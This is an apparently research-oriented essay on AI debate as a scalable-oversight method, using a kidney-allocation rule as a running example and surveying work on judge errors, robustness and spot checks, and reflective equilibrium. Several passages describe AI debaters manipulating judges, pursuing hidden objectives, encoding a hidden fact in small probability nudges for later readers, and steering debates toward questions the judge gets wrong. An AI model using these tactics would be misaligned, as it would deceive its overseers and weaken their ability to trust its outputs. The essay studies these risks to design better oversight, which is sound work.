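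Politics mixes facts and values, much as the kidney rule does. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

An opponent could have challenged those inaccurate claims, and the experiments on COVID-19 suggest that this would help. But someone can argue for or against counting age without making any false factual claim, so an opponent would have less to expose. Testing this would require an experiment with human judges, opposing AI debaters and value questions.

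### True, relevant and chosen for effect

A debater can also win honestly while using the debate for another purpose. Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task objective, which is to win, from a *latent objective*, which is some other effect it wants the debate to have. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. From the many ways to prove this, it picks evidence that points towards neglected maintenance, because it wants the judge to blame the people responsible for maintenance.

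The same could happen with kidneys. Suppose Alice correctly claims that the survival data behind sub-claim (a) are unreliable, and she could cite a dozen errors to prove it. She chooses four that all come from one hospital, and Bob can't point to any false statement in her argument. Grace reaches the right verdict, but she also comes away thinking that the hospital is careless, a month before the region decides whether to close its transplant unit.

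Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the protocol in which Alice states the probability that a rater would say yes. That protocol tolerates small errors, so Alice can nudge every probability slightly up if a hidden yes-or-no fact is true and slightly down if it is false. When K is 1, the simplest case, nudges smaller than 1/2,400 barely affect her chance of winning. But the information about the hidden fact accumulates with the number of rounds times the square of the nudge. With nudges of 1/2,400, that product reaches 1 after nearly six million rounds, and by then the transcript contains a substantial part of the information needed to determine the fact.

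The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over many rounds as well as her error in a single round. Over a window of 100 rounds, he can catch a steady bias a tenth the size of what he could catch before, but the verifier has to do more work. This would not catch Alice if her nudges alternated in a pattern known to someone who reads the transcript later.

Grace would never notice a nudge of a twenty-fourth of a percentage point, so the theorem is about leaking information to whoever analyses the transcript, not about persuading the judge. The bridge example is closer to manipulation, and the remedy does not address it. The example is also plausible. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as judges asked about the debated claim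 itself. That accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, but it is what one would expect if a debate changes more beliefs than the one in dispute.

### Learning or manipulation?

Suppose Grace thinks before a debate that age must not count, and afterwards that it is allowed to. In the detective experiment, the end of the story shows whether a judge's change of mind was an improvement. Grace's question has no answer key to settle whether she learned something, as Alice will say, or Alice manipulated her, as Bob will say.

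One way to decide is to tell Grace what Alice did and ask whether she still agrees. She might learn that Alice tried forty openings on a simulation of her and used the one that worked best. If she then takes back her answer, something was probably wrong with how she reached it. An advantage of this test is that Grace decides for herself what counts as fair influence. But people are poor at seeing what has influenced them, as Krügel and colleagues' readers were, so Grace may sincerely endorse an answer she would never have given without Alice's tactics. Bob can also abuse disclosure. Every debater picks the arguments most likely to convince, so Bob can make a good argument sound like a trick by telling Grace that Alice picked it for that reason.

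Researchers can also test a persuasive device directly instead of asking the judge about it. If the device works equally well for both answers, its success does not show which answer is better. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test. They had an answer key, but to calculate the 8.6 points they only needed to know which side had used the device. Researchers could already run the same experiment on (b).

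The test would be expensive, because detecting a single device of that strength would take about 260 judges, half seeing it on one side and half on the other. Some arguments also support only one side, such as "Older patients have already had more years of life." If that argument persuades people and nothing comparable works for the other side, either it is a good reason or the judges share a prejudice against the old, and the test can't distinguish the two. The test can also flag something harmless, such as clear writing, which helps either side.

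The remaining test is whether Alice gave Grace reasons or got around her ability to weigh them. Exhausting her, flattering her or repeating a slogan gets around it, while telling her how long patients survive on dialysis gives her a reason. This test is closest to what people ordinarily mean by manipulation, but it is the hardest to apply. One could check whether a judge's stated reasons change along with her verdict. Something similar happens with AI models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models that debated moral dilemmas cited more similar values when they agreed on a verdict (0.40 to 0.48 on a measure of similarity) than when they disagreed (0.25 to 0.30). But a manipulator can supply a new reason along with the new verdict, and people often find reasons for a verdict after reaching it.

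The three tests agree on crude cases but disagree on the ones that matter. The answers in the table are only plausible guesses about (b).

| What Alice does | Would Grace still agree if she knew? | Would it work as well for Bob? | Does it get around her reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters Grace | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Writes twice as much as Bob | Perhaps | Yes | Mostly |
| Tells the true story of one young patient, picked from thousands | Perhaps | Yes, with an older patient | Disputed |
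| Argues that older patients have already had more years of life | Probably | No | No |

The young patient's story is the difficult case. Grace may have had no idea what waiting for a kidney is like at 25, and she may learn this better from a story than from a table of survival rates. If so, the story gives her knowledge that an informed judge would have. But Alice picked that patient because the story would move Grace, and an equally true story about a 70-year-old patient might have moved her the other way. Debate at least makes it likely that Grace hears both stories, which is better than hearing one. She would still have to decide whether the number of years already lived should matter, which is leaf (b) again, so the line between learning and manipulation depends partly on the question under debate.

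### Showing the judge less

If nobody can reliably identify manipulation, designers might limit the opportunities for it. *Low-bandwidth oversight* means limiting how much the judge sees, for example to a short question and a few verified facts, because long messages give a debater more ways to influence her. If he may use only 1,000 approved sentences, the designers can try each one on a panel beforehand, but they can't test all 10³⁰ messages he could write by choosing any ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000.

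The protocols in the theorems already work somewhat like this. In the debate over a million kidney decisions, the judge reads only the one decision that the debaters still dispute, but in the experiments with people, she reads every speech. Liu and colleagues' 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric on a judge who reads every speech. A judge who reads only the disputed decision might be harder to sway.

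The best evidence that limits help comes from Kenton and colleagues, who capped the length of Bob's criticisms and so stopped him from winning by volume. They note the drawback that a short criticism may leave no room to explain a subtle error. At 150 words, Bob already used bold type and emphatic language, and he sometimes dominated the debates.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the drawback more exactly in a toy model. The world is a list of facts, and the debaters take turns truthfully revealing them to a judge who draws perfect conclusions but will hear only a limited number. If each debater can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, the verdict is correct, because the honest one can reveal everything relevant. With fewer turns, it can be wrong. Suppose that weighing the gain against the loss in (c) depends on twelve facts,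 and each debater may reveal five. If Alice reveals five relevant facts and Bob reveals five irrelevant ones, Grace decides without the other seven, even though neither debater has lied to her or played on her feelings.

So the right length limit depends on the leaf. A judge may need little more than the eight-word question "May a patient rank lower because of age?" to answer it, although she might answer better if she knew what old age and dialysis are like. Sub-claim (c) needs at least a page. Short messages also don't prevent framing effects, since a single sentence can cause one.

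Somebody also has to write the list of approved sentences. If it includes "older patients have already had their turn" but nothing that Bob could use in reply, its author has more or less answered (b) before the debate begins.

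## How many wrong answers can a protocol survive?

The experiments on wording and rhetoric give no reason to expect a judge to be right every time. A protocol that relies on her therefore needs to reach the right verdict even if she makes a few mistakes. The debate over a million kidney decisions could not do this. It narrowed the dispute to decision 612,345 and asked the judge one question, so a wrong answer would have made the wrong side win. The debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues settled by reading 23 bits have the same weakness, because the less a verifier reads, the more the verdict depends on each thing she reads.

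Debate is only partly responsible, though. In that example, M recommended the rule if at most 10,000 decisions were unfair, and the true number was 10,001. A judge who answered all million questions herself would also have reached the wrong verdict if she had mistaken one unfair decision for a fair one. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, describes it as a shortcut through a computation that someone could in principle run in full. He points out that systematic human bias can make the full computation go wrong even without the shortcut.

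### Letting the sceptic overwrite answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) no longer assumes that the judge is always right. It assumes only that she is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Random variation in her answers is a smaller worry because M can ask the same question many times, but repetition doesn't help with questions she reliably gets wrong.

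His proposal requires Alice, who defends the claim, to win even if the judge's mistakes fall in the worst possible places. Bob, who attacks the claim, chooses up to a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose M shows the judge 1,000 sample decisions and recommends the kidney rule if she calls at most 100 of them unfair. With ε at 1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers. If the judge calls 40 decisions unfair, he can raise the tally to 50, and Alice still wins. If the judge calls 95 unfair and misses ten others, Bob can correct those ten answers, which raises the tally to 105, and Alice rightly loses. But Bob can also change ten correct answers to "unfair", so Alice loses at a tally of 95 even if the judge made no mistakes.

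If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument would survive any set of errors of the permitted size. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters, who could use only sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

The list of questions that Bob wants to overwrite could also be too long to write down. In Irving's solution, which resembles cross-examination, the verifier saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the claim. Whenever a question comes up, she asks Cliff whether to overwrite it and then resets him, so that he can't adjust his list during the debate. She also asks him random questions to check that he doesn't overwrite more than his allowed share. Alice and Bob both continue from the saved state, so they know what Cliff will do. The weakness is that Cliff must work out before the debate which of the judge's answers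 will matter, and Irving isn't sure how to let him do this gradually.

### Rare mistakes in ordinary questions, common ones in debate

A judge's error rate depends on the set of questions being judged, and Irving objects that his own proposal doesn't specify that set. One candidate is the *natural distribution*, the questions that people ordinarily get. Another is the *induced distribution*, the questions that debates end on once the debaters have trained to win.

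Suppose a judge answers questions about transplants, and ordinarily 1% of them centre on the story of a single sympathetic patient. She gets 80% of these wrong, but only 0.2% of the others. Trained debaters discover this and learn to steer 60% of debates towards such a story.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions where debates end |
|---|---|---|
| Share about a single patient's story | 1% | 60% |
| Judge's error rate on those | 80% | 80% |
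| Judge's error rate on the rest | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Judge's error rate overall | 1% | 48% |

The judge is no worse at her job, but the debaters have found the questions she is bad at. Something like this is likely to happen in practice. Kenton and colleagues expect unrestricted debaters to exploit the judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that when people train AI systems on human approval, the mistakes that remain are mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Roger Dearnaley, replying to Irving's post, added that tiredness tends to produce random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. A single number ε does not distinguish between these kinds of error.

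Researchers can at least observe the induced distribution by watching which questions trained debaters end up on. They could then test the judge on those questions, although the next round of training would probably make the result out of date.

The choice of collection also determines how much Bob can do. If he may overwrite the answers to 1% of the questions where debates end, he can't make up for a judge who gets 48% of them wrong, and Alice will win with false claims. Letting him overwrite 48% would cover the judge's mistakes, but hardly any argument could survive that many changes. If he may instead overwrite the answers to 1% of ordinary questions, he can change just enough to correct every mistake in the example, but this creates a problem for honest claims.

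### An oracle that never errs

The computer scientist Wei Dai described this problem in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing the judge with a halting oracle, a black box that reports whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do in every case. Suppose Alice claims that a program T will stop. She can't prove it herself, so her argument must use the oracle's answers about T and related programs. These programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer without exceeding his share, and Alice loses even though the oracle itself never makes a mistake.

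The kidney rule is in a similar position. Questions about who should get a kidney must make up far less than 1% of the questions people ordinarily answer, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them. Alice might try to argue from another subject, such as who should get a place in a lifeboat. But she would still need a leaf connecting that subject to kidneys ("Does age matter for a kidney in the same way as for a place in a lifeboat?"), and Bob could overwrite the answer to that too.

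Dai asked whether Bob chooses his questions after seeing the claim, and in the version with Cliff, he does. If he had to choose them beforehand, he couldn't aim so precisely at one subject. But an honest Bob would then need to know all the judge's mistakes in advance, including those irrelevant to the claim.

Irving's replies addressed Dai's other question, how anybody would set ε, but not the halting oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant that analogy was. Still, the problem it raises seems hard to avoid as long as Bob's share is a share of everything people might be asked. One repair is to count mistakes only among the questions that a particular computation uses, as several results from 2026 do.

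### Forty spot checks

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers it receives are wrong, even if a wrong answer changes which questions come next. Irving wanted arguments to hold up even if the judge made mistakes, whereas Chen and colleagues use robustness to catch a lying prover without a second AI system to point out the lie.

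If the judge would call 60,000 of the million kidney decisions unfair and the limit is still 10,000, a prover who wants the rule to pass has to misreport at least 50,000 answers, or 5% of the total. As in the protocol for polynomial oracles, he cryptographically commits to a record of every question and answer, then proves that M recommends the rule given that record. The verifier picks entries at random, asks the judge those questions, and rejects the claim if any of her answers differs from the record.

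Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 40 here. If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that 40 random checks miss every false one is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 200 checks, the chance is less than one in 28,000. Spot checks did not help when the true tally was 10,001, because the prover needed only one false answer.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cryptography. After the AI model has worked out its record, the verifier saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The model can't adjust an answer to fit the other questions because restoring its state removes any memory of them. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

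A test of the method used the kind of six-pixel digit classifier that judged Irving and colleagues' early debates. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The verifier needed about 76 answers from the classifier to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion, whether the vote had 256 answers or 67 million. That many random checks is enough only when the vote is so lopsided that the prover must falsify roughly 30% of the answers to change the result.

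In the kidney example, the slack has to cover the judge's mistakes as well as the prover's lies. If a computation tolerates 5% wrong answers and the judge errs on 3% of the questions, only 2% is left for lies, and the formula gives 100 checks instead of 40. If she errs on more than 5%, the output may be wrong even if the prover reported every answer faithfully.

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when people supply the answers, because a result that would reverse if a few answers changed is "not very meaningful". They suggest creating robustness through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

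Redundancy works well against scattered mistakes. Suppose an argument needs all of ten premises, and the protocol puts each one to 100 people, who would all say yes if they made no mistakes. Changing the verdict would take 51 wrong answers on a single premise, or 5.1% of the 1,000 answers. Mistakes spread evenly at a rate of 5% would not change it, since every premise would still pass by 95 to 5. But a prejudice against older patients would be concentrated on the premise about age, and if 60 of the 100 people shared it, the verdict would be wrong even though 94% of the answers were right.

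### A debate about 99 papers

Random spot checks are inefficient when some parts of an argument matter more than others. Li and colleagues return to debate and let Bob direct his checks to the parts that matter most. They also want to solve the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest Alice can easily produce a flawed argument that Bob can't efficiently refute. Bob may be sure that the argument is flawed without knowing where, so he needs a strategy that works even then.

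In one example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to believe this if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet this test. If there is actually no majority, at most 49 papers meet it, so at least 17 of her 66 fail. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without having read any of them, and have at least a one in four chance of finding one that fails. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single failure would remove the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

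These cases differ in their *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ (rho). Each part of the argument gets a weight, and any set of parts whose failure would overturn the conclusion must weigh at least 1 in total. ρ is the smallest combined weight of all the parts that meets this condition. When errors in any 17 of the 66 papers would be enough to overturn the claim, each paper needs a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When an error in any one of 50 papers would be enough, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. Bob draws parts at random in proportion to their weights. If the claim is false, his chance of drawing a false part is at least 1/ρ.

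The two kinds of robustness are closely related, because an ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. If it tolerates 5% wrong answers, its ρ is at most about 20. The K-Lipschitz condition in the debate over percentages served a similar purpose.

In the protocol, the parties agree on a limit for ρ in advance. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which of them are true. If ρ exceeds the limit, Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob draws a part, Alice splits it, and they continue for d levels until the judge answers the question at the bottom. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of drawing another false claim, so he reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

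With a ρ of 4 and five levels, a single debate has a one in 1,024 chance of catching a lying Alice. About 4,700 debates would then catch her with 99% probability, and each would need one answer from the judge. The full tree, with 99 parts at each split, has 9.5 billion leaves. With a ρ of 50, reaching 99% would take 1.4 billion debates.

This guarantee holds for each claim individually, whereas an earlier protocol for the same class of arguments guaranteed honesty only on average over many claims. The difference matters to a region deciding on a single kidney rule.

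Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better with a black-box judge. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, checking the argument takes on the order of ρᵈ questions, even with an honest Bob's help. With fewer questions, there is always some set of leaves that would reverse the conclusion and that the questions would probably miss.

The bound is consistent with the debates in which the judge answers only one question, because it counts the questions that Bob and the judge ask in total, and in those debates Bob has already predicted the judge's answers to all the others. Getting below the bound would require some knowledge of how the judge reaches her answers, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment.

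Their proofs treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, so a low ρ protects against her mistakes only indirectly. If the judge would wrongly reject 5 of the 66 good papers, an Alice who can predict this will claim 61 and win, because 61 is still a comfortable majority, though ρ rises to about 5. If Alice claims 66, she loses if Bob draws one of the five, and a dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses would deliberately pick one. The honest debater therefore has to know both the subject and the judge's mistakes.

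Alice also has to know the answer to every part of her argument. Irving explains that without this requirement, one could extend almost any question to polynomials and produce plenty of independent evidence for the answer. But the evidence would concern points such as (37, 64), where Alice doesn't know what the judge would say.

### When one premise decides

Many arguments about values consist of premises that must all hold. If a conclusion needs all q premises, one false premise can overturn it, so each has a weight of 1 and ρ is q. If every split in a tree has this form, ρᵈ is the number of leaves, and the protocol saves no work.

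The table gives four ways to argue for the kidney rule. The last two pool many weak considerations, such as life-years gained, the effect on families and fairness to people who have waited, and adopt the rule if most of the considerations favour it.

| Argument for the rule | Failures needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (b) and (c) must all hold | 1 | 3 |
| Ten premises must all hold | 1 | 10 |
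| 21 of 30 considerations favour it | 6 | 3.5 |
| The same, but 8 of the 21 depend on one shared assumption | 1 | 4.5 |

The three-part argument has a lower ρ than the two-thirds majority of papers, so Bob would probably have no grounds to object to it. Yet a wrong answer to leaf (b), whether a patient may rank lower because of age, is enough to reverse the verdict, because ρ measures how hard it is to find a false part by drawing at random, which is easy with only three parts, and not how much damage one mistake by the judge can do.

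Bob wouldn't need to draw at random, because everyone can see that (b) is the contested part. Splitting the claim has therefore achieved little. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to still disagree on some parts of a hard question, and they consider decomposition useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Leaf (b) is shorter than the original question, but it may not be any easier to judge.

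In the argument from 30 considerations, the judge can be wrong about any five of the 21 without changing the verdict. But this margin can be illusory if the errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. If the papers are independent, together they make danger look unlikely. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, a mistake in that theory could make them all wrong.

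In the kidney case, eight of the considerations might assume that a year of life is worth the same at any age. If the judge is wrong about that, all eight fail, and six failures are enough to overturn the majority. Listing the shared assumption as a part raises ρ only from 3.5 to 4.5, so the argument would still pass a limit of 5. If Alice doesn't list it, ρ stays at 3.5.

Pooling also raises moral problems. Alice could split the years gained by patients in their twenties, thirties and forties into three considerations and get three votes instead of one. Someone who thinks age must never count believes the other considerations can't outvote that rule, so treating it as one consideration among 30 rules out his view before the debate begins.

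Li and colleagues consider their limit on sensitivity natural. They think people should be "very suspicious" of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments at every step and is also highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence. This is good advice for long arguments, where small chances of error on each premise add up.

But some moral questions depend on one principle. Suppose a region proposed to take kidneys from prisoners without their consent. The argument against this needs only two premises, that nobody may take a person's organs without consent and that the policy would do so. It fails if either premise is wrong, but most people would trust it more than a tally of 30 considerations.

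They could well be right to rest the verdict on one principle. If the judge has a 99% chance of being right about the principle, and the facts are not in dispute, the verdict is right 99% of the time. If she instead took a majority among eleven considerations, judging each correctly 70% of the time and making independent mistakes, she would reach the right verdict only 92% of the time, even if all eleven really pointed the same way. An argument that depends on one premise is only as doubtful as that premise, so the trouble with (b) is more that careful people disagree about it than that the verdict depends on it.

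In Li and colleagues' debate protocol, the limit on ρ allows a short argument that depends on one principle, whether the principle is about consent or age. Irving's overwriting rule blocks both arguments if Bob's share covers the leaf in question, because Bob can reverse the answer.

For the rule about age, Irving's result may be better. If (a) and (c) hold, Alice can't establish that the region should adopt the rule, because Bob can make the answer to (b) "no". She can't establish that it shouldn't either, because he can make the answer "yes". The region learns that its decision depends on an answer that isn't trusted under the protocol.

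For the prisoners, the same result seems absurd. The region could avoid it with a list of questions that Bob may not overwrite, which would include consent but not age. But whoever wrote the list would have to decide which moral convictions are safe from error, and people have been just as certain of convictions that almost everyone now rejects.

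## Can careful reflection supply a better standard?

Any protocol that allows for the judge's mistakes needs an estimate of how many she makes. If Bob may overwrite a fraction ε of her answers, ε should be at least the fraction she gets wrong. Wei Dai asked Irving how anybody could measure that fraction. An examiner can mark her answers to chemistry questions against a key, but nobody has a key for leaf (b), whether a patient may rank lower because of age.

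Irving suggested that where extra effort makes answers more accurate, researchers can put a sample of questions to a team with more expertise and time, then see how often the judge agrees with the team. As an alternative, he suggested raising ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lowering it a little, though he conceded that this "isn't amazing".

### Checking Grace against a panel

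Suppose the region draws 300 leaves at random from the kind it expects to meet. Grace spends ten minutes on each, and a panel of five people spends a week on each, or about 30 person-years in total. She disagrees with the panel on 18 leaves, or 6%. If the panel is always right, her error rate is about 6%. If the panel is wrong on 4% of the leaves, her error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, depending on how many of its mistakes she shares.

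For empirical leaves, the region can eventually estimate the panel's 4% too, because it will find out how many patients over 65 died waiting. It has no similar way to learn whether age should have counted. If Grace and the panel share a prejudice against older people, the comparison will show perfect agreement on (b).

Extra effort does not always help either. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect were as sensitive to wording as those who were not told to. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether raters do better with more time, and cites research suggesting that people should make very hard choices quickly, as well as very easy ones. The comparison works best when the judge lacks information. A panel that interviews fifty dialysis patients probably knows better than Grace whether a year on dialysis counts for as much as a year with a working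 kidney.

Tuning ε requires being able to recognise useful work. In AI safety research, Irving's example, researchers would notice if the protocol rejected nearly everything, including results they had other reasons to trust. Suppose instead that the protocol passes 15 of 20 proposed kidney rules when ε is 0.1%, and 3 of them when ε is 1%. The 1% setting is too strict only if some of the 12 additional rules it rejects deserved to pass, which is what the region wanted the protocol to find out. If the region tunes ε until it gets enough new rules, ε will reflect how many rules the region wants, not Grace's error rate.

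### The weather app and the philosopher

Hiring a moral expert would solve the problem if the region could identify one. The philosopher Sarah McGrath explained why this is hard in an interview for *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Anyone can check a weather app's prediction of rain in the next half-hour by going outside, and people who can't make shoes can still tell which cobbler's shoes last. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, reach different conclusions about ethics, and people can decide which of them is more reliable only by using their own moral judgment.

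A person with terrible moral judgment will probably choose advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can find a good guide by seeing who gets to the destination. Credentials don't help much either. Singer once proposed that moral experts reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main theories, know the facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that attentive undergraduates would nearly meet this standard, and that professors who easily exceed it contradict one another.

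McGrath regards the difference from other fields as one of degree. Unrest, for example, may be evidence that a society is unjust. But unrest is hard to interpret in the kidney case, since older patients might protest against a fair rule that denied them transplants. She also suggests using a track record. If I have often disagreed with you about moral questions and have usually come to accept your view after more experience and discussion, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree.

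A protocol could use that idea to test Grace's judgments by asking her a set of questions now, asking them again after a year of reflection, and counting how many of her answers stayed the same. This requires no outside expert, but it counts every change of mind as a correction, and some changes are for the worse.

### Programs that test themselves

In some parts of computing, people can measure an error rate without an answer key. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how around 1990. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method with a program meant to calculate remainders.

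Suppose the program takes a whole number from 0 to 699 and returns its remainder on division by 7. The remainder of a sum equals the sum of the remainders, minus 7 if that total is 7 or more, so the remainder of 100 can be checked against the remainders of 37 and 63. A tester picks two random numbers in the program's range, runs the program on both numbers and on their sum (starting again from 0 after 699), and checks whether the three outputs follow this rule. She doesn't need to know any of the correct remainders. If the outputs often break the rule, the program is often wrong.

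A program that answers 0 to everything passes this test every time, so the tester also checks that adding one to a number raises its remainder by one. That program fails the new check immediately.

Dai's question also has an answer for related functions such as multiplication followed by taking a remainder, for which Warmbrand gives the number of tests needed. After about 6,900 rounds of the addition test and 192 of the neighbour test, a program that is wrong on at least one input in 16 will fail with 99% probability, and one wrong on fewer than one input in 864 will pass with 99% probability. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail.

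The method can also correct mistakes. Suppose the remainder program is wrong on 5% of numbers, including 100, for which it answers 5 instead of 2. The user splits 100 into two numbers at random, such as 37 and 63, and adds the program's answers, 2 and 0. Each number is random on its own, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 10%. If the user repeats this with eleven random splits and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong at most about three times in 10,000.

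This property would be useful in a judge. Trained debaters steer towards the questions she gets wrong, but they would gain nothing by this if the protocol could replace any question with random ones whose answers together determined its answer. The method works only for certain classes of functions, as MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* point out. Somebody has to know how the right answers are related before anyone can test whether a program's answers are related in that way.

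### What could anyone assume about values?

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies the same idea to AI systems whose answers people can't mark, such as a program that evaluates chess positions better than any human. It describes a check as a pair of conditions that people can verify. Whenever the first condition holds between some questions, the second must hold between their correct answers. The paper assumes that correct answers exist, even though nobody knows them.

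For values, several relationships might serve.

| Assumption | What it would catch | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent descriptions get the same answer | Framing effects | Few people, though they disagree about which descriptions are equivalent |
| "Better than" is transitive | Cycles like Grace's | Temkin |
| Swapping two patients' names changes nothing | Favouritism | People who think we may favour our own family |
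| A policy that is better for everybody is better | Spite | Some egalitarians, if it greatly increases inequality |
| The value of a policy is the sum of its benefits | Almost any inconsistent scoring | Moral holists |

These checks can set a lower bound on a judge's error rate, but not an upper bound. If transitivity holds, a cycle of three comparisons contains at least one false answer. So if 12% of randomly chosen triples of policies produce cycles, at least 4% of her comparisons are wrong.

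Two judges might both score a policy by adding up the years of life it gains. Hana counts every year equally, while Ivan counts each year after age 65 as a tenth of an earlier one. Both pass every check in the table, including the last, but they will disagree about many rules that weigh age. One of them may be like the program that always answers 0, which is perfectly consistent but nearly always wrong.

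To tell them apart, a tester would need a fixed relationship between particular cases, like the one in the neighbour test. "A year of life at 70 is worth as much as a year at 30" would be enough. But most of the region's disagreement is about that claim, and a tester who could assume it would have little need to test the judges.

Starting from facts alone won't supply the missing relationship either. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so justifying them requires some appeal to human judgment. We would still have to decide which judgments to appeal to.

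### Rawls's job description for a judge

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for settling conflicts between people's interests. He started with what amounts to a specification for a trusted judge, picking out competent judges and then the judgments of theirs that are most likely to be right.

A competent judge, in Rawls's account, has normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case. She is reasonable, meaning she looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her own biases. She also has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, so she can weigh each as if it were her own. Rawls deliberately avoided defining her by her opinions. He wanted to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' decisions fit them, and the argument would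 be circular if accepting the principles were what made a judge competent.

This largely avoids the difficulty Wright met when he required a judge to be morally suitable, because most of the traits on Rawls's list help people find things out in any field. Sympathy is the exception, since someone must still decide whose interests deserve it.

Even a competent judge can be tired, frightened or bribed, so Rawls added seven conditions for a *considered judgment*. In a debate, leaf (b) meets some of these conditions but not others.

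| Condition on the judgment | How leaf (b) does |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for giving it | Easy to arrange |
| She doesn't stand to gain by it | Mostly, though she may need a kidney one day |
| It settles a real conflict, preferably an ordinary one that isn't very difficult | Fails if the debaters argue about invented rules |
| She has looked into the facts, and everybody concerned has had a say | Partly, since she hears the debaters but no patients |
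| She feels certain of it | Varies from judge to judge |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | Doubtful, if raters split 75 to 25 |
| She didn't reach it by consciously applying a principle | Fails if a debater argued from a principle and she followed the argument |

The conditions therefore exclude many of the leaves for which a protocol most needs a reliable answer. Rawls wanted to collect considered judgments from easy cases and look for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead any competent person to the same decisions, case by case. People could then apply the principles to cases on which their intuitions were unclear, instead of using considered judgments to settle those cases directly.

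An explication could replace the judge in some debates, because its principles could become part of M, the procedure that the debaters argue about. But several sets of principles may fit all the easy cases, and then those cases can't settle which set is right. "Give the kidney to whoever gains the most years" and "give it to whoever has lived the fewest years" both favour a healthy woman of 30 over a frail man of 80. But if the choice is between a healthy man of 70 who would gain eight years and a sick woman of 30 who would gain four, the man gets the kidney under the first principle and the woman gets it under the second.

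Some critics think Rawls's procedure promises more objectivity than it delivers. Alican (2017) argues in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that the procedure's outcome was "more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed".

### Adjusting in both directions

Twenty years later, Rawls described *reflective equilibrium*, the method that most moral philosophers now use. In 1951 he had treated considered judgments as data that principles had to fit, but in reflective equilibrium the judgments can be revised too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a process in which a person revises judgments and principles to fit each other, taking account of any relevant arguments and theories.

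Suppose Grace is convinced that age must never count, and also that a child should get a kidney before a man of 80. When she notices the conflict, she can drop one conviction or look for a principle that explains both. She might try "everyone should have a chance at a full life", which favours the child but still forbids a hospital to prefer a patient of 40 to one of 50 merely because he is younger. She then tests the principle on other cases. If it implies that nobody over 80 should ever get a kidney, she may reject that implication and revise the principle, or accept it and give up a long-held judgment. She has reached equilibrium when none of her beliefs gives her reason to revise another.

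In *narrow* equilibrium, Grace would only remove inconsistencies from her first opinions. In *wide* equilibrium, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from economics, psychology and other subjects. Ideally, she would consider every principle to which she could plausibly conform her judgments, but Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

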